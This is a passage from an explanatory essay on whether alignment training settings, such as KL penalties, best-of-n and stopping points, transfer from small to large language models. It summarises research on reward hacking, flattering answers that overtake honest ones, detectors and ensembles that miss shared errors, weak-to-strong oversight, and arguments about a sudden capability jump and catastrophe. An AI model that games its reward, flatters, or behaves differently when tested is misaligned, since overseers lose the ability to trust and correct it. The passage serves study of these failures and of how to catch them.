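Here k measures how quickly extra compute reduces errors, and E sets the level of the line. The researchers fitted the law to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict k for the 72-billion-parameter model. They report an R² above 0.99, and the same formula fit Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

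This test covers only a 2.25-fold increase in model size. The formula also implies that errors fall toward zero with enough compute, which puts the ceiling at 100%, as the power law wrongly did for ScaleRL. It may therefore be badly wrong over a longer range even if it is accurate over the one tested.

Few researchers have extrapolated the settings themselves, but Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, did so for agents playing two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. At each compute budget, they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four sizes of network. They fitted trends to budgets up to 10^16 arithmetic operations and used them to predict the best learning rate and batch size at 10^17. Agents trained with the predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best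 settings in the search.

The sign of a weak trend can still be uncertain. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues describe the best learning rate as rising slightly with compute in the fit up to 10^16 operations, but it falls slightly in the fit that includes 10^17. The error made little difference because performance was nearly flat around the best settings.

They also predicted performance using Elo ratings, the measure of relative strength used in chess. An agent was counted as beating another on a test level if it scored higher there. At ten times the largest budget in the fit, the forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points in win rate, and at 100 times by about 11. Average game scores were much harder to extrapolate.

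| Forecast | Fitted range | Predicted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | 1,500–50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours | Ceiling of 0.645 predicted, about 0.65 observed |
| Cheng and colleagues, 14B model | 200 steps | Up to 350 steps | Best formula depended on the training problems |
| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | 0.5B–32B parameters | 72B parameters | R² above 0.99 |
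| Zheng and colleagues, settings | Up to 10^16 operations | 10^17 operations | Scores 1% to 2% below the best |
| Zheng and colleagues, performance | 10^15–10^17 operations | 10^18 and 10^19 operations | Win rate off by about 6 and 11 points |

Elo ratings are less suitable for safety because they only compare agents with each other. A developer who wants a model to cheat on fewer than 1% of tasks needs to predict the cheating rate, which a smoother relative measure can't replace.

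### Where trends break

A broken power law has different exponents in different ranges. Suppose the share of solutions that cheat grows in proportion to C^0.1, where C is compute, up to a break point, and in proportion to C^0.5 beyond it. Even a perfect fit to data from before the break would predict that the share grows by a factor of 1.6 between the break and 100 times that compute, when it would actually grow tenfold.

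More flexible formulas can describe such curves, but they can't predict where a break will occur if the data show no sign of it. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its formula accurately extrapolates how agents improve at StarPilot with more training, and how error rates on a mathematics competition change as models reason for longer. Both datasets came from earlier papers, so these tests are weaker evidence than the prediction Gao and colleagues made in advance.

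In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. They suspect that the agents first learned to fight enemies and then found that entering a dungeon earned more reward. If so, agents that switched to the dungeon no longer needed to fight, so a small network had enough capacity and got more practice from the same compute. The researchers left the 10^14 runs out of their Craftax fits for learning rate and batch size, and doubt that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement learning environment.

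A language model's pretraining loss usually follows a smoother trend than its performance on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite their own 2025 finding that as little as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks ability appears suddenly as models grow, and on others larger models do worse, or first worse and then better. They predict loss instead, because models pretrained on the same data tend to have equal capabilities when their losses are equal. This approach probably won't work for alignment settings, since alignment training is meant to change behavior without changing the pretraining data.

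Even within reinforcement learning, a good forecast for the training task may not extend to other tasks. The two formulas that Cheng and colleagues compared predicted mathematics scores much more reliably than coding or planning scores. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mathematics training kept improving mathematics scores but made larger models worse at logic puzzles. The performance law doesn't describe refusal rates or hack rates either.

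### Smooth reward, abrupt behavior

Reward can change smoothly while the behavior that earns it changes abruptly. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this for policies that maximize reward exactly. If every reward changes by at most ε, the highest achievable total discounted reward changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But if two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the best policy switch from one to the other.

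Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one both score 1.00, and the optimal policy always gives the honest one. A new reward model scores the flattering answer at 1.01. The best achievable reward rises by only 0.01, but the new optimal policy always flatters. A plot of reward against scale would show almost nothing unusual.

Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness removes the jump, though it lowers reward somewhat. A KL penalty has a similar effect. By the reweighting formula, raising one answer's score by 0.01 multiplies its odds by 1.1 at β = 0.1, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.001. A small β therefore turns the jump into a very steep slope. Many recipes for mathematics and code set β = 0, which removes the penalty and its smoothing effect.

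Near-ties are probably common in language, where many answers to the same prompt are about equally good. A larger reward model will score them slightly differently, so a small change in β or in the reward model could have a larger effect than the reward curve indicates. But the theorem describes the optimal policy, and it shows that sudden changes are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur. Real training starts from a reference policy and usually stops well before the optimum, so a policy that has always given honest answers may take a long time to shift toward flattery if the reward for flattery is only 0.01 higher.

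### Fits that yield a safety setting

The performance laws for reinforcement learning are an S-shaped curve, a power law and a straight line in log compute. All of them keep rising or level off, so even a perfect forecast from one wouldn't show when true reward will start to fall. These laws also come mostly from tasks with checkable answers or game scores, where proxy and true reward are nearly the same.

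The trends that Zheng and colleagues fitted predict settings that control how efficiently an agent learns. The closest of their settings to a safety setting is the strength of a bonus for randomness, which works like a KL penalty toward a policy that chooses every action equally often. In a preliminary search at low compute, the best strength stayed the same across budgets. They used 0.01 in Starpilot and 0.001 in Craftax, so the game seems to have mattered more than the scale.

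Lourie and colleagues tried to model how pretraining settings affect loss across model sizes, with no consistent success. Ignoring how the settings' effects change with scale was a strong baseline, which suggests that a complicated trend is not always worth fitting. However, their larger models were also less sensitive to these settings, and larger models may not be less sensitive to a KL budget.

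Two of the fits can produce a KL budget. Gao and colleagues' measured coefficients imply a best budget for each size of reward model. However, they made their advance prediction by extending existing curves to larger n, and did not test where the peak falls for a reward model or policy of a new size.

Aouad and colleagues come closest to a law for the budget itself. Their logarithmic rule adjusts the budget for more preference data but not for a larger policy, and they didn't test the rule against the measured location of the peak.

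A performance curve would be even less useful for setting a refusal cutoff, since the best cutoff also depends on how much harm could result from failing to refuse a dangerous request.

Researchers could test a budget forecast directly at moderate scale. They could fit a and b for policies of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters and publish a predicted range for the best budget at 8 billion. They would then train the 8-billion-parameter policy well past that range while measuring true reward. If true reward peaked inside a narrow predicted range, that would support extending the trend a little further. If the predicted range ran from 67 to 182 nats, as in the illustrative example, even a correct forecast would leave most of the tuning to do.

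## Retuning at the new scale and the risk from a sudden capability gain

When a forecast is too imprecise to use, a developer can tune the settings on the large model itself. This requires some estimate of true reward at the new scale, which could come from people, other reward models or a warning sign that tends to accompany reward hacking. Retuning works only as well as that estimate, and much of the argument that a sudden gain in capability could lead to catastrophe also depends on how good the estimate is.

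### Fresh human comparisons

The most direct estimate comes from having people compare responses from successive checkpoints during training. Detecting ordinary overoptimization doesn't take many comparisons. Suppose a later checkpoint gives the better response in only 45% of pairs. If labelers always recognized the better response, 400 comparisons would put the expected result two standard errors below an even split. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as they would if each independently picked the better response 84% of the time. The expected win rate would then be 46.6%, and the same test would take about 870 comparisons, a small addition to those used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

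Developers can also use new comparisons to retrain the reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes updating reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback.

This approach fails when labelers share a mistake. If the policy has learned to make wrong answers convincing, more comparisons only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since a sample of 870 has an 8% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

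### Several reward models

An ensemble of reward models is cheaper than human raters and can score every response. Coste and colleagues tried two cautious ways of combining the scores, which worked at β = 0.01, and a plain average, which worked best at β = 0.1 when labels were noisy. One reward model that badly overrates a response can still raise the average, so the right β depends on how the developer combines the scores.

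A gold reward model provided the labels in those experiments. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times with different random seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time.

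Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so an ensemble works better when its members come from different runs. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models achieved an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Ensembles of five such models reached 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% when they also differed in pretraining. Coste and colleagues used ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, which require no extra pretraining.

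Even the diverse ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so checking for disagreement between members did not reveal the errors.

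*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal explanation. Averaging removes independent errors, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error remains. If m judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

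σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

The ensemble is therefore worth m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The ensemble's true worth could be somewhat higher, because the test measured errors against another judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

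They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If three judges give a response scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, its true quality could be 3, or it could be 1 with every judge overrating it by about 2. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as a checked answer.

Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems. For another 27%, a correct answer was available but a wrong one scored highest. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly did better than the average. Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit on the error of the combined scores, but they had only 80 pairs of labeled responses and estimated that a useful limit would require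 around 100,000.

### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model's internal representation of a response can also serve as a warning sign. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to compress each response into a representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. They tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gold score fell late in training with ordinary reward models of the largest size, but kept rising with InfoRM, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

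They also noticed that hacked responses were outliers in the compressed representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found the same pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, and used it to measure hacking. They compute each new response's Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses, which is roughly the number of standard deviations from the center of that group, allowing for correlations between dimensions. They flag a response if the starting policy would produce one that far from the center less than 1% of the time.

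If the representations follow a normal distribution, about 1% of the starting policy's own responses exceed this limit. If the share of responses over the limit rose to 20% during training, the developer would have a reason to stop or to raise β. The limit is a probability and the developer measures the distances afresh for each model, so it should carry over to a new scale better than a raw distance. Miao and colleagues also penalize the distance in training, as an alternative to the KL penalty.

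An outlier isn't necessarily a bad response, though, because a policy that has found a better way to answer may also move away from the starting policy's responses. A flaw that the reward model can't distinguish from quality might produce no outliers, because the representation keeps only what the reward model has learned to reward. The researchers used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses, so their results provide little evidence about hacks that GPT-4 would miss. The compression strength is also another setting to tune.

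Other signals come from the policy, such as the growing share of partly correct programs that Beigi and colleagues saw before cheating became frequent. Developers need to validate all of these signals at the scale where they will use them.

### Changing β during a run

A developer can adjust β as training proceeds instead of looking for one good value. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language-model agent, which reads the training curves, diagnoses a problem, chooses new settings and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. Another agent checks each run every 15 minutes and stops any that looks unlikely to beat the best so far. The search tries up to 16 stages of training and keeps the sequence with the highest validation score.

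The table shows the best sequences for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The fixed recipe is one that the researchers had tuned on other tasks.

| Task | β in successive stages | Test score, fixed recipe | Test score, LLMZERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.003, 0.005 | 33.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 | 39.0 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.002 | 65.8 | 82.2 |
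| General science | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.002 | 53.2 | 58.5 |

The agent changed β in 12 of the 13 transitions, more often than any other setting. In the chemistry run, it raised β fivefold after the KL term in the loss grew 16-fold and responses became 40% longer with no gain in validation score. In the music run, it doubled β, then reversed the change after the validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. The score then rose to 83.0%.

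If the best β changes several times within one run, there may be no single correct value to carry over from a small model to a larger one. But the agent usually changed the learning rate, the sampling temperature and other settings at the same time, so the experiments don't show how much β contributed. Fang and colleagues also reused the music schedule on the other three tasks. It did slightly better than the tailored search in chemistry, almost as well in general science, and worse than the fixed recipe on biomedical questions.

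In separate searches on music theory for models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, test scores rose by 31 to 40 points over the untrained models. The method therefore works at several sizes, but these results don't show whether the best β changes with size. Each search on the 4-billion-parameter model took between about 4,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, with only 5,000 training examples per task. Searching the same way on a model a hundred times larger would be very expensive.

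A poor starting value can also have a lasting effect. In a smaller experiment with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the search reached 61.5% from the usual settings but 56.1% from a deliberately bad β of 0.01. The quality of the agent mattered more. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the 61.5% result, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 39.5%, below the 44.0% from default training with no search.

The most serious weakness for safety is that the search relies on its validation score. In the general science run, that score rose slightly during one stage while the test score fell. These tasks all had reference answers, so the scores could not diverge far. If a flawed reward model supplied the validation score, choosing the best of 16 stages by that score would be another form of best-of-n selection against a proxy, and it would favor the settings that produced the most successful reward hacking.

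### Tuning best-of-n and finding that no value works

Best-of-n is easier to retune because it requires no training of the policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduce HedgeTune, which estimates the best n from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-n achieves

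R(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the top percentiles as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that R(n) either increases throughout, decreases throughout, or has a single turning point, so a simple numerical search can find the peak.

For illustration, suppose that the true reward equals the percentile, except that the very highest-scoring responses exploit a flaw and are worth nothing.

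| Share of responses that exploit the flaw | Best n | True reward at n = 1 | True reward at the best n | True reward at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A developer who tuned n to 10 on a policy that rarely found the flaw would lose some quality by keeping that setting for a policy that found it 5% of the time. Retuning to n = 4 would fix this. If the policy found the flaw 30% of the time, selecting with the reward model would not help at any n, and the best choice would be to ignore the reward model.

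Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible cases as n increases. True reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a developer who tests only small values of n would see only the early decline and could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

In tests with 44-million-parameter proxies, HedgeTune found the peak in true reward when there was one. A separate simulation, where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, compared ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring response, with a tuned, softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring one. From about n = 50, the softer rule achieved around 10% more true reward.

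HedgeTune needs true scores for the responses that the reward model ranks highest, and a random sample contains few of them. At n = 100, more than 99% of the chosen responses come from the top 5%, but a random sample of 1,000 has only about 50 responses in that range. Khalaf and colleagues describe the calibration as a one-time step, which is reasonable for a fixed policy and reward model. A new policy changes r(u), so the developer has to repeat the calibration.

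Other settings can also fail either because the chosen value is wrong or because the method has no safe value. A developer can check which by measuring true reward as optimization increases from zero. If true reward peaks above zero optimization, retuning can help, but if it is highest at zero, the reward model has to change. For β, zero optimization means a penalty so strong that the policy stays at the reference policy. If the reference policy is dangerous, no value of β makes the model safe.

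### When the overseer is weaker than the model

These tests all assume that someone can recognize good work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports experiments in which the overseer is less capable than the model. The researchers trained a small model from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap the student recovered. If the small model scores 60% and the large one would score 80% when trained on correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

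Students generally did better than their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks. When the task was to predict which response people preferred, as a reward model does, they usually recovered only about 10%.

To keep students from copying their supervisors' mistakes, the researchers mixed each weak label with the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1:

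training target = (1 − w) × weak label + w × student's prediction

They used w = 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, reaching these values gradually over the first 20% of training. If the supervisor is certain of 0 and the student predicts 1, a weight of 0.5 puts the target halfway between them, while 0.75 puts it closer to the student's prediction. They give no reason for the difference when describing the method, but a higher weight makes sense if a larger student is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

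This change raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels when the students were smaller. A developer who tested it only on small students might have rejected a method that worked very well at the larger scale, which is a worse mistake than choosing a slightly wrong weight.

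The best stopping point also depended on how much stronger the student was than the supervisor. When the gap was small, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training, but when it was large, accuracy often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's errors. A developer who chose the stopping point using a student only slightly stronger than the supervisor would therefore train a much stronger student for too long.

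Weak labels were a poor guide to when to stop training. On language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the correct labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, while stopping according to the weak labels recovered only about 5 more. The stopping point mattered less with a better training target. For large gaps, the two stopping rules differed by 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the mixed target.

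Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging. But the supervisors were language models, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that their errors may be hard for students to imitate. Human errors could be easier to learn, especially if they are systematic.

Later work raises the same concerns. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be both accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long. In a follow-up on the original language datasets, the research group EleutherAI used w = 0.5 by default and decided when to stop training based on weak labels. A developer whose overseers are weaker than the model would also have to rely on weak labels for this decision, since correct labels would not be available.

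### The argument from a sudden gain

The argument that badly transferred settings could cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. Developers tune alignment settings on models weaker than the one they will use.
2. The correct values depend on capability.
3. Capability can jump between tuning and use.
4. Nobody catches the resulting error before it does serious harm.

The best-known account of such a jump comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who predicted a "sharp left turn" in the 2022 essay *A Central AI Alignment Problem*. In this scenario, an AI's abilities begin to generalize far beyond its training, but its alignment does not. The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors instincts that led them to have children, but once humans became intelligent enough, they invented contraception.

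Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in *AGI Ruin*, published the same year, that fast gains could simultaneously break many of the conditions alignment depends on. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that engineers can experiment on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods then have to work the first time on one that could.

These arguments go further than the four premises, which require only that the old values be wrong at the new scale. Soares expects current methods to fail altogether, in which case no KL coefficient or stopping point would be safe. A developer who accepts the narrower argument could respond by retuning, but retuning would not prevent the failure Soares expects.

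Once the large model exists, a developer can retune settings that were chosen on weaker models. Collecting a few hundred human comparisons or recalibrating best-of-n costs little compared with training the model. Searching over many reinforcement learning runs costs much more, so developers are more likely to skip it. Retuning also can't find errors that the overseer doesn't recognize.

The evidence that correct values depend on capability is mixed. Two GPT-3 policies of different sizes had almost the same best KL budget. In weak-to-strong training, however, the best stopping point came much earlier when the student was far stronger than its supervisor. Some changes with scale also make an old setting safer, such as a larger reward model, which can support more optimization, so an old KL budget would only be too cautious.

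Those who expect gradual progress dispute that there will be a sudden jump in capability. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that AI will probably transform the economy over several years before any extremely rapid change. In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope attributed the jump in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned in their lifetimes, and argued that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove. But even if progress is gradual across the world economy, one company's new model can be much more capable than its last, and the transfer of settings depends on the gap between those two models.

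Intermediate checkpoints can make such a jump smaller. Suppose an exploit appears once in a million responses at one checkpoint and becomes ten times as common at each of the next three. A developer who samples 10,000 responses at each checkpoint has a 63% chance of seeing it when its frequency reaches one in 10,000, and will almost certainly see it at one in 1,000. If the frequency instead jumps a thousandfold between two checkpoints, the developer gets no early warning but will almost certainly see the exploit at the second checkpoint, before release.

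A sudden gain can therefore cause a catastrophe only if the model does serious harm during training or testing, or if the tests miss the problem. They could miss it because the overseer can't judge the model's work, because the model behaves differently when tested, or because the failure is rare. Christiano made a similar distinction in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then.

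Weak-to-strong experiments give some evidence of how much intermediate models could help with oversight. In chess, using each model to supervise a slightly larger one worked better than having the smallest supervise the largest directly. It brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in predicting human preferences. Dividing a large capability jump into smaller steps doesn't help if each step still passes on the overseer's errors.

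Staged release addresses the premise that nobody catches the error in time. A developer first gives the model to a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This works well for errors that are common and recoverable. If a dangerous failure occurs once in a million sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has only a 1% chance of revealing it, while a service with ten million sessions a day would have about ten such failures daily. Staged release also gives no protection if the first failure is irreversible or happens inside the company before the release begins.
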